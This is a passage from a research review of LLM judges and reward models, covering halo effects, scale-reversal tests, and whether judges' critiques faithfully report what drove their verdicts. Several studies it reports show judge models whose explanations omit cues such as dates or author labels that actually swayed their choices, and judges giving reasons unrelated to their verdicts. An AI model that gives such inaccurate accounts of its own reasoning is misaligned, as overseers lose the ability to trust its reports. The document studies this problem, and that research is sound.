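Equal weights would be a poor choice for many tasks, but weights can depend on the request without depending on the response. Zheng and colleagues' own system calculates them from the travelers' requirements before it receives any plan, giving more weight to people who are harder to satisfy. ArmoRM's gating layer also takes only the prompt as input. Weights set this way can suit the subject, as Feuer and colleagues asked in their prompt, and an outsider can still inspect them.

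When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, Zheng and colleagues' system led to better plans than an ordinary judge did, with group utility of 7.07 against 6.50. It was also the only one of four rewards that improved fairness between travelers. But the system scored each traveler separately and checked facts with tools, so these gains can't all be attributed to the fixed weights.

### Halo

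Computing the total outside the judge doesn't help if all the scores reflect one overall impression. Suppose the wrong figure in A gives a judge a poor impression of the whole summary. The judge might then lower A's completeness score from 4 to 3, even though A covers every finding. Psychologists have documented this halo effect in human ratings since at least 1920.

Some positive correlation between attribute scores is normal, because good responses tend to be good in several ways. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes that the response people prefer usually has higher attribute scores in total. But correlations above 0.93 between correctness, style and the other attributes look like a severe case of scores collapsing into one. The amount of correlation varies by task. In *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025), a reward model for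 software agents scores each step on five dimensions, and every pair of dimensions has a correlation below 0.47. The paper calls this independence, which overstates it, but scores on several dimensions evidently don't have to collapse into one.

To measure halo, researchers have to separate it from these real similarities. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried this with 12 LLM judges and 977 Portuguese essays, each scored on five competencies. A statistical model predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Sunkavalli then measured how strongly the prediction errors were correlated across competencies. This correlation, the residual halo, averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The ordinary correlations between the scores were higher, from 0.48 to 0.79.

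Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and analysis, including a comparison with trained human raters. That comparison used different essays for people and judges and suggested that the judges were at or above the human range. Sunkavalli then added a check in which the judges scored the same two sets of English essays as the human raters, on the same traits.

| Essay set | Residual halo, LLM judges | Residual halo, two human raters |
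|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. But the check was exploratory, and Sunkavalli commissioned it after seeing the first result, so the question remains open. The figures also depend heavily on the method, since the human raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges. Residual figures from different studies therefore can't be compared directly with each other, let alone with the raw correlations of 0.93 on Arena-Hard Auto. Those correlations show that the five scores carry little separate information, but not that the judges have more halo than people.

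Agreement with human ratings isn't enough to show that a score measures the attribute it is named for. If human raters lower their completeness ratings because of a wrong figure, a model that predicts those ratings perfectly will also give lower completeness scores because of it.

One remedy is to ask for each score in a separate call, so that the judge hasn't already written the others. Rao and Callison-Burch made this their main method for that reason. When Sunkavalli tried it with six inexpensive judges, the median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a decrease.

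Separate calls can reduce accuracy. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, compared them with joint calls for 12 judges, using macro-F1 as the measure of accuracy. Separate calls were 3.0 points less accurate when the judges also had to write rationales, but only 0.2 points less accurate when they didn't. Asking for rationales raised accuracy by 1.4 points in joint calls and lowered it by 1.5 in separate ones, with the largest loss on truthfulness. Joint calls with rationales were therefore the most accurate arrangement, about 1.6 points ahead of separate calls without them. A developer who wants more distinct scores may have to accept slightly lower accuracy.

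### When one attribute affects another's score

Scoring each attribute in a separate call doesn't make the scores independent, because the judge still reads the whole response each time. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, describe a case where Llama 3.3 70B was asked to judge only the relevance of a news summary. Its written analysis listed missing details, which bear on relevance, but also described the summary as disjointed, which is a matter of coherence.

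Li and Chaturvedi measure this dependence with a method called CorrGap. It starts from texts that people have rated on several attributes. To test a judge's relevance scores, it divides the texts into two groups. In one group, people rated relevance about as highly as the other attributes. In the other, relevance was unusually high or low by comparison, as in a rambling summary that includes everything important. The method makes this division separately among texts with the same human relevance score, so both groups have the same mix of scores. It then measures how well the judge agrees with people in each group:

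$$\text{CorrGap} = \bigl|\,\text{corr}_{\text{similar}} - \text{corr}_{\text{different}}\,\bigr|$$

If the judge's relevance scores depend only on relevance, the two correlations should be about equal. If coherence also affects those scores, the correlation should be lower in the second group, where relevance and coherence differ.

Li and Chaturvedi tested 10 language models on news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews, with up to three ways of prompting each model. Every combination of model and prompting method had a statistically significant gap in agreement on at least some attributes, and in each case agreement was lower where the attributes diverged. The average gap ranged from 0.12 to 0.22. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best overall result, but its gap on news summaries averaged 0.20. Larger models agreed better with people but didn't reliably have smaller gaps.

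One comparison suggests that scores built from narrow checks are better because coherence and fluency have fewer ways to affect them. FactScore, an older method, measures consistency by splitting a summary into small claims and counting how many the source supports. Its gap was 0.05 to 0.06, which wasn't statistically significant. When the same language models wrote a general analysis and then scored consistency, the gap was 0.12 to 0.22.

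Telling the judge to ignore the other attributes is easier, but it didn't reliably work. The average gap rose slightly for two models, from 0.183 to 0.186 and from 0.161 to 0.163, and fell slightly for a third, from 0.164 to 0.161. Li and Chaturvedi's DimCheck removes irrelevant evidence from the judge's written analysis and asks for a new score based on what remains. It reduced the gap for all three models, but only by 10% to 15%. Human annotators' judgments about which analyses contained irrelevant evidence mostly matched DimCheck's results, so it seems to have removed the right material. Much of the gap probably remained because the judge could still read the text itself.

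Halo in the human ratings could also produce gaps. Li and Chaturvedi found that annotators agreed about equally well in both groups of texts, and took this as evidence against halo. But annotators who share a halo would also agree, so agreement can't rule it out.

### Renumbering the scale

The numbers on a rating scale are labels too, so if a rubric says that 5 means excellent and 1 means poor, reversing the numbers shouldn't change a judge's assessment of a response. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* They gave seven LLM judges the same criteria with the numbers reversed, then converted the scores back. On a five-point scale, a reversed score $s$ becomes $6 - s$.

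Some judges change their scores even when nothing in the prompt changes, so Kim and colleagues also ran the original rubric twice. They subtracted the agreement between the original and reversed scores from the agreement between the two identical runs:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

When the models scored news summaries, reversing the scale lowered Gemma 4 31B's agreement with its own scores by 16.9 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 4. Gemma repeated its scores 97.7% of the time when nothing changed and gave the same score under both rubrics 80.8% of the time, compared with 86.2% and 81.9% for GPT-5.4. Without the baseline of unchanged repeats, the two models would look equally reliable.

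Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal caused extra disagreement in 34 of 35 combinations. In 30 of them, the extra disagreement exceeded the 2 points that Kim and colleagues allowed for ordinary variation. So a coherence score of 4 depends partly on how the judge tends to use the number 4 as well as on the description next to it.

On news summaries, six of the seven judges were most affected on coherence or relevance and least affected on consistency with the source. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge has something definite to check when scoring consistency but must supply its own standard for coherence. This explanation fits the FactScore result, but they offer it only as a hypothesis. On another benchmark, safety was among the most affected attributes, although its criteria were fairly explicit.

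Averaging the original and converted scores makes the result depend less on one direction of the scale. It also slightly improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 tests, but it requires judging everything twice.

Two judges may each score consistently but use the same scale differently. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. But on a scale of 0 to 1,000, their average scores differed by up to 219 points, and moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. A uniform shift wouldn't affect a comparison between two responses scored by the same judge, but it would affect any rule with a fixed threshold, such as rejecting responses that score below 3 for safety.

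### Nobody seems to have audited ArmoRM's scores

All this evidence about label validity comes from judges that received a written rubric. ArmoRM computes its scores with a linear layer fitted to ratings, so it can't misread a rubric or reverse a numbered scale. But it could still have learned a halo effect from those ratings, including GPT-4's. All 19 scores also come from the same hidden state, so information about one attribute is available to every other score.

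No published study seems to have tested whether ArmoRM's 19 scores measure the qualities they are named after. The closest is Nadaf's study of reward model internals, which used pairs of responses grouped under helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. For each group, Nadaf identified the ten network components that contributed most to the reward. In a scalar reward model, these were nearly the same for all four groups, while in ArmoRM they overlapped only about half as much. This suggests ArmoRM treats different qualities somewhat differently. But the analysis used an average of ArmoRM's 19 scoring directions, so it can't show whether the "correctness" score responds to correctness. Each of Nadaf's tests for biases such as length and confidence also used only one to three pairs.

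A proper audit would change one attribute at a time. Correcting the wrong figure in A should raise the correctness scores and leave the verbosity and coherence scores almost unchanged. Padding B with filler should raise its verbosity score but not its correctness score. Repeating these edits over many responses would show which scores also change when other attributes do.

Researchers already rely on these names being accurate. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains a small language model on preferences built from pairs of ArmoRM scores, such as honesty and safety, then evaluates it on five scores. Three of the five were not used in training, and the paper uses them to represent unseen preferences. If ArmoRM's scores mostly reflect one general impression, a language model could improve on all three without learning anything about the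 attributes they are named after.

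## Whether a critique reports what moved the verdict

A critique such as "Misstates one figure" is clear, and anyone with the report can check it, but nothing guarantees that it affected the verdict. Attribute scores do determine the reward when it is computed from them, though it is uncertain what they measure.

People who trust critiques usually argue that a critique shows why the judge reached its verdict because the judge writes the critique first. A language model computes each new word from all the text before it, so the critique is part of the input to the verdict.

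### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

The first premise is often false, because many evaluation prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, and an explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it.

When the reasoning comes first, it can settle the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to measure how close LLM judges had come to answering that the evidence was conflicting, using the probability of that answer at the start of the verdict. The method failed because the judges had already committed to an answer in their reasoning, and the verdict only repeated it. But the argument requires the reasons themselves to settle the verdict, and a judge could write "B is the better summary" in its first sentence and spend the rest of the critique justifying it.

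The second premise is true but weak. The critique is only one input to the verdict, which can also come straight from the response. Something in the response can also shape both the critique and the verdict. Suppose B's brevity leads a judge to write a warm critique that praises B's tone, and the warmth of the critique leads the judge to choose B. The critique did affect the verdict, but it attributes to B's tone a preference that began with B's brevity.

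Two kinds of experiment can detect when a critique fails to report what moved the verdict. In the first, a researcher removes, swaps or corrupts the critique while leaving the responses unchanged. If the verdict stays the same every time, the critique probably played no part in it. In the second, a researcher changes an irrelevant detail of the input, such as a label naming the author. If the verdict changes and the critique doesn't mention the label, the critique has left out something that affected the verdict.

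Nobody seems to have published either experiment on a trained generative reward model such as RM-R1 or DeepSeek-GRM. The closest evidence, on whether CLoud's rewards depend on its critiques, is mixed. The other evidence comes from prompted LLM judges and question-answering models.

### Editing the text

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran an experiment close to swapping a critique. In one of their four tasks, a model graded a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false and then giving a total. The items have fixed weights, so each set of marks implies exactly one grade. The researchers flipped some of the marks, left the student's answer unchanged and asked for the grade again. In another task, the model answered yes-or-no questions about a claim and then judged whether the claim was true.

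The table shows how often the final decision followed from the model's own marks, and how often it followed from both those marks and the edited ones.

| Model | Grading: own marks | Grading: own and edited | Fact-checking: own answers | Fact-checking: own and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 22% | 72% | 41% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92% | 68% | 84% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 75% | 85% | 50% |
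| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 64% | 81% | 59% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 70% | 45% | 10% |

Edits to Qwen3 32B's work show that it often didn't base its fact-checking verdicts on its written answers, although an observer who saw only the unedited work would conclude that it did.

The larger models followed the edits better in grading than in fact-checking. Somov and colleagues connect this to how much a model needs the intermediate step. Without a checklist, the 12 models they tested averaged 82% accuracy in fact-checking and 27% in grading. Choosing between two short summaries is probably more like fact-checking, since a capable judge can often pick the better one without writing anything.

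Some of the failures could be arithmetic errors, so Somov and colleagues also let the models pass their marks to a tool that computed the result. This largely closed the gap, whereas firmer instructions to follow the marks helped only a little. The remedy is the same as computing a total outside the judge, and it can't be applied to a free-text critique because it requires marks that imply a single answer.

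Researchers can still measure how much an answer depends on free text by cutting the text short. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, stopped a model's reasoning after each word-piece and forced it to answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability of its original answer after the first $k$ of $T$ pieces, and $p_T$ the probability after all of them. Their measure is

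$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means that the model would have answered the same way, with about the same confidence, at any point in its reasoning.

They applied this to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, which is also how developers train judges like RM-R1. With a 3-billion-parameter model and 40 reasoning tasks, the score fell during training on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On tasks where the reasoning ended up mattering little, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The score rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

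The same may happen to judges, since a verdict with two possible values seems a likely place for it, but this is a guess. Wang, Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques beside correct verdicts, which fits the guess, but they compared those critiques with human ones and didn't edit them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found two remedies. Training the model on a few good examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning raised the score, and so did adding the score to the reward, which didn't reduce accuracy.

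Cutting the text short is an imperfect test because it also removes information the answer may need. *CRoS* (2026) scrambles the reasoning instead.

### Changing an irrelevant detail

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, added a made-up line about each of two responses, for example that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the lines. On explanatory answers from Reddit, GPT-4o chose the first response 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. No explanation from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the date, and they praised qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

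*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version with six judges. On short stories, swapping the dates moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. Two judges did better on the Reddit answers, where Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%. Their choices shifted by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, their choices shifted nearly as much (31 and 29 points), but they mentioned the dates in only 0% and 5% of their explanations.

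To be faithful, a judge needs to mention the date only when the date decides its verdict. If that happens in a third of cases, Gemma's 46% mention rate might be enough, provided the mentions fall in the right cases. A mention rate of zero can't be enough when the date shifts verdicts by 30 points. The date can be relevant to a factual answer, because an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. That could justify a preference based on the date, but the judge would still need to mention it.

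The bigger problem is that these experiments asked the judge models for a choice first and a reason second. The experiments show that a judge's explanation can leave out what influenced the choice, but they don't test critiques written before the verdict. The judge models are also fairly old.

### Misleading labels and evidence-first judging

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested labels together with a possible remedy. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters served as judges, and each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries under every condition. In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases, so neither should have won. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

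The labels credited one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences from the source. The judges saw no labels, "true" labels, swapped labels or placebo labels that looked credible but carried no information. In a fifth condition, they judged with the swapped labels and then received the "true" ones. (When one model wrote both summaries, even the "true" labels were wrong about one of them.) Tapwal and colleagues wanted to know whether the judges were *cue-invariant*, which means that the verdict $r$ depends on the texts $X$ and not on the labels $C$:

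$$P(r \mid X, C) = P(r \mid X)$$

They require the same of the explanation, so its measurable properties shouldn't change with the labels either.

Each judge worked under three protocols. In the baseline, it gave a verdict with a brief explanation. In the criterion-guided protocol, it also had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the Proof-Before-Preference protocol, it first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the document or the summaries. Once the notes were locked, the judge used only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion. The total scores determined the verdict.

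The table shows how often the judges changed their verdicts when the "true" labels replaced the swapped ones.

| Judge | Brief explanation | Criterion-guided | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

The difference is large, but the labels may not account for all of it. No condition had the judge reconsider without new labels, and small models may change their answers just because they are asked again. The evidence-first judges also had less to revise. Without labels, they called 82% to 94% of pairs a tie, which was the right answer for most of them.

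The first verdicts show the same pattern. Without labels, the judges that gave brief explanations never called a tie and split their choices fairly evenly. With "true" labels, three of the five chose the summary credited to a language model all 1,000 times. The criterion-guided judges called 71–84% of pairs a tie without labels and 8–22% with them. The evidence-first judges barely changed.

The results with swapped labels are harder to interpret. Under the baseline, Mistral and Zephyr again chose the same summary all 1,000 times, although it was now labeled as the older program's work. A simple preference for work by language models can't explain that. The labels clearly affected these judges, but I can't tell how.

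Tapwal and colleagues then padded one summary in each pair with redundant text. Padding moved 9% to 14% of the criterion-guided judges' verdicts towards the longer summary, compared with 4% to 11% for the baseline and at most 2% for the evidence-first judges. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone gave almost the same figures. So naming the criteria didn't protect the judges, even though one of them was conciseness. It may have made things worse by letting the judges justify a preference for length in terms such as completeness.

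But this is a poor test of reasoning by criteria before a verdict, because the prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print for the criterion-guided judges puts the verdict before the explanation. Only the evidence-first protocol clearly puts the reasons first, so its advantage could come from the order, the quotations, the scoring or all three.

Tapwal and colleagues checked whether the explanations changed with the labels in cases where swapping the labels did not change the verdict. They converted the explanations into lists of numbers called embeddings and measured the distance between them on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). The averages for all five judges were between 0.75 and 0.81, which they took as substantial rewriting. That would put the explanations closer to opposite than to unrelated, which is odd for two accounts of the same choice between the same texts. Even a sound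 measure of this kind couldn't show whether a reason had changed or only its wording.

The study covers only small models and summaries, and it gives no confidence intervals. It also doesn't show that the locked notes determined the scores. A judge can ignore the labels and still write notes that have nothing to do with its verdict, so Tapwal and colleagues call cue invariance necessary but not sufficient. Their printed prompt tells the judge to use only the notes, but it also contains the summaries and the labels. A direct test would be to edit the locked notes and check whether the scores change accordingly.

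### Naming a standard without depending on it

A critique often names the standard it applies, such as accuracy. Similarly, a legal decision is supposed to rest on a particular article, precedent or clause. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) told seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to reason step by step, name the authority they relied on and then give a verdict. The researchers then kept the facts of each case but substituted an unrelated authority.

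In one example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. That may violate Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but it has no obvious connection to Article 3, which prohibits torture. A model that applies the article it names should usually give different answers when asked whether the staff violated Article 8 and whether they violated Article 3.

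The models named the right authority 67% to 100% of the time. Swapping that authority changed the verdict in 30% to 77% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, and in 43% to 50% of questions about contracts.

Two articles can lead to the same answer, so the models may have used the authority in some of the cases where their verdicts didn't change. The fairest comparison uses only cases where the right answers differ. Each model had 12 such cases among the contract questions, and a model that answered correctly would have changed its verdict in all of them. The models changed it in 50% to 67%. On one set of human-rights cases, swapping the article changed 31% to 59% of verdicts, while rewording the question without changing its meaning changed 14% to 23%. So the verdicts depended on the authority, but much less than the models suggested by almost always naming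 it.

On a fourth set of questions, Sadhu and colleagues replaced only the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe," and at most 22% of answers changed. This is weaker evidence because the surrounding text may have contained everything needed to answer. With about 30 cases per comparison, all these figures are rough. The prompt also required the models to name an authority, so it is less impressive that they named one.

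*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar gap for an LLM judge. The test used 493 pairs of responses, each pair replying to the same conversation, with one response written to satisfy a given criterion and the other to violate it. A 7-billion-parameter judge's verdicts differed in the intended direction in only 37.7% of pairs, were the same for both responses in 44.4%, and differed in the opposite direction in 17.8%. Critiques from this judge could name the criterion correctly every time and still reveal little about what produced the verdicts.

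Even a true and relevant remark in a critique may have had no effect on the verdict. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on a benchmark where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. A small classifier that read the judges' internal activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. Many of the judges therefore contained information about which answer was better and still chose the other one. The researchers also located internal pathways that carry position and length bias by editing the activations of 41 judges.

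Information that a researcher can read from a model is distinct from activations that change the verdict when someone edits them, and both are distinct from information that the judge actually used. A critique that correctly states that response A misstates a figure shows that the model had detected the error, but the verdict might still have come from response A's length.

### Whether leaving something out is unfaithful

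Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over too many parts for a few sentences to describe them all. An explanation may leave out one factor and still be accurate about the others, which they call incompleteness.

Zaman and Srivastava studied models answering multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a line that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the written reasoning from the three smaller models didn't mention it. By the usual test, reasoning that omits the hint is unfaithful. But when they replaced this reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of these cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected the answer in those cases even though it left out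 the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write 16 explanations for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of the 16 mentioned it was about 90% for one small model and stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the increase from sampling more explanations as a sign of incompleteness. But if every explanation had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, a chance of about 13% would be enough to reach 90% over 16 tries, so someone who reads a single critique would usually see no mention of it. When the hint was hidden in the formatting or the metadata, extra explanations hardly raised the small models' chance of mentioning it.

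Their most interesting experiment separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning written for each. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\,], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,]$$

The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning, and the indirect effect comes from using the new reasoning without the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

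The same calculation would work for a judge. Suppose it prefers summary B with probability 0.60 when there are no labels. Adding a label that credits B to an expert, while keeping the original critique, raises the probability to 0.65. Removing the label and substituting the critique the judge wrote with the label present, which doesn't mention the label, raises it from 0.60 to 0.80. The direct effect is 0.05 and the indirect effect is 0.20, so the label acts mainly through the critique.

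Zaman and Srivastava use results like this to argue that such reasoning isn't merely written after the fact, and that seems right. But that doesn't make the reasoning a good account of the decision. In the example, the critique favours B because of the label, but a reader would think the judge had found merits in the text. As with the warm critique about tone, the critique influences the verdict, but a reader can't tell from it what shaped it.

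One weakness of this evidence is that the language model that checked whether an explanation mentioned the hint caught only 31% of the real mentions in a manual check. However, Zaman and Srivastava got the same results on a stricter set of cases, where the words of the hint didn't appear at all. Another weakness is that they tested question answering, not judging.

Their distinction is still useful because faithfulness comes in degrees, and a critique can correctly report one reason for a verdict while omitting another. If a critique attributes B's win to its correct figures, a researcher can put an error into B, and a changed verdict would show that the reason was real. The researcher would still have to add and remove the expert label to find out whether it mattered too. The first test is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether accuracy counts. Finding a hidden bias takes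 the second, and the developer can't tell from the critique which label to try.

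## Whether critiques give the reasons people give

A critique can give the same reasons as a human annotator, and so look trustworthy, without being faithful to how the reward model reached its judgment. A faithful critique can also give reasons that an annotator would not.

A judge might prefer summary B to summary A only because B is shorter, yet write that A misstates a figure. Annotators would give the same reason, but the error would have played no part in the judge's verdict. If the judge wrote that B is better because it is shorter, regardless of what the user asked for, the critique would be faithful, but hardly any annotator would agree with it.

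Agreement with human reasons still matters, because a judge whose critiques never mention wrong figures may not be detecting them. Agreement is also easier to measure than faithfulness, because a researcher needs only the critique and the reasons a person wrote.

### Counting the reasons a critique recovers

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a 2026 study by Alibaba's Qwen team, measures how well a critique's reasons match those people give, and calls this rationale consistency. The researchers took 250 HelpSteer3 examples from each of four areas (general chat, code, science and technology, and multilingual tasks) and had GPT-5 split the annotators' written explanations into separate reasons. For example, "A runs over the limit and misstates one figure" would become two reasons. They kept examples with three to seven reasons, averaging 4.4.

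The judge also lists its reasons, most important first, before giving a verdict. Another language model then compares each human reason $i$ with each of the judge's reasons $j$ and gives the pair a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. A vague remark such as "A is less accurate" should score 0 against "A misstates one figure." Each reason can take part in only one match, so one broad remark can't cover three human reasons. Over $N$ examples, rationale consistency is

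$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

where $\pi$ is a set of matches and $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human reasons for example $k$. Suppose annotators gave three reasons about the two summaries: A is too long, A misstates a figure, and B leaves out a finding. A critique that identifies the wrong figure (1.0), half explains the problem with length (0.5) and misses the omission scores 1.5 out of 3, or 0.5.

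This score measures recall, so extra reasons never lower it. To stop judges from gaining by writing long lists, the researchers had every judge list the same number of reasons in the tests, for example five. With a limit of five, no judge could score above 5/7 on an example with seven human reasons.

In one example, a user asks for "powerful ads" for something called Tips, about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100." Response A has four slogans with hashtags. Response B has three slogans, with a heading that describes them as under 100 characters. Annotators preferred B and gave four reasons: A leaves out the name Tips, A uses hashtags, A's slogans exceed 100 characters, and B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

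Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, both chose B. o3-mini's reasons were that B mentions the limit, uses emoji and labels its options clearly, none of which matched the four human reasons. o3's reasons matched three of the four, missing only the one about hashtags. Both models would get full marks on a benchmark, but a judge that credits a response for saying it obeys a limit, without checking whether it does, could easily reward a false claim next time.

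The example also shows how much the human list depends on interpretation. The user didn't specify whether the limit was in words or characters, and response A has only about 65 words. A judge that took the limit to mean words could reasonably leave out the third reason, but would lose a quarter of the score for doing so.

### What the best models recover

The Qwen team tested 19 models, and the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. o3 and o3-mini were similarly accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash differed in the same way. Rationale consistency can therefore distinguish between judges with similar accuracy.

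The measure seems fairly stable. Matching with a different language model hardly changed the scores, and the ranking of the judges was similar on 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). But a score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one annotator's reasons another annotator would recover. The human lists combine comments from several people, so a careful person working alone might also miss many of the reasons.

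The Qwen team calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment." This is looser than the term's original meaning, which is that a model's goal differs from the one its developers intended and the model behaves well in training so that they won't change it. Nothing about o3-mini's answer suggests such a plan. A model that is worse at checking responses would produce the same result.

### What training on verdicts does to the reasons

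The researchers compared training on verdicts alone with training on a reward that also depends on the reasons. The last column shows the share of the judge's reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other.

| Training | Consistency, HelpSteer3 | Consistency, creative writing | One-sided praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 | 17.8% |
| Verdicts only | 0.21 | 0.17 | 62.0% |
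| Verdicts and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse, although the judge learned to pick the right response about equally well under both rewards. Instead of identifying where an error was, it came to make general remarks such as "Response B is more detailed." Training did little to preserve careful checking, which barely increased the reward.

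The fall in one-sided praise to almost zero is weak evidence that the judge's comparisons improved. GPT-5 was told to keep only faults when splitting the human explanations, so the lists used in training contained no praise, and a reason like "B gets every figure right" could never match anything on them. Training on those lists would have removed praise from the critiques whether or not the comparisons improved.

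On creative writing, which was not in the training data, rewarding the reasons raised consistency by only 0.01 over the untrained model. The main benefit was preventing the drop in consistency that came with training on verdicts alone.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

The combined reward multiplies two parts. One is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The other is average precision, a measure from search-engine research that gives more credit when matching reasons come early in the list:

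$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{right verdict}] \times \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot I(k)$$

Here $I(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose a critique of the summaries gives three reasons in this order: the wrong figure, the tone and the excess length. If people also gave three reasons, and all but the tone match, the critique scores $(1 + 2/3)/3$, or about 0.56. If the tone came first, it would score $(1/2 + 2/3)/3$, or about 0.39. If the judge then chose A, the critique would score 0 in either order.

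The 30-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% for the same model trained on verdicts alone. A 14-billion-parameter version gained about as much on RM-Bench and more on JudgeBench. The Qwen team then used each of the two 30-billion-parameter judges to train a language model. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, the language model scored 69.1% with the new judge and 62.0% with the verdict-only judge. On hard prompts, it scored 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

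These gains are better evidence for the method than the rise in rationale consistency, because the training directly rewarded consistency, and a judge can't find the correct answers on JudgeBench just by writing critiques that sound like an annotator's.

The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. That reward did not depend on the verdict, and the result shows that training can improve a critique without making the verdict follow from it.

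### Whether poor reasons harm later training

*R-Align*, a paper from StepFun and Tsinghua University, tested whether poor critiques matter if the verdicts are right and the developer cares only about the language model. It compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference reasons, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

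They trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's performance on other tests collapsed with RRM-32B and kept improving with Qwen3-14B.

The researchers then compared seven judges on what they call a fidelity score, the share of all verdicts that are right and have matching reasons. This score is closer to rationale consistency than to faithfulness, since it compares texts and doesn't test what caused the verdict. The fidelity score on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.947 with the later performance of the language models, compared with 0.366 for accuracy.

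Most of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. Across the other six judges, the published scores give correlations of about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. All six are versions of the same two Qwen models, so the test is narrow as well as small. The collapse with RRM-32B shows that a judge can have a serious problem that isn't reflected in its accuracy, but not that accuracy is usually a poor guide.

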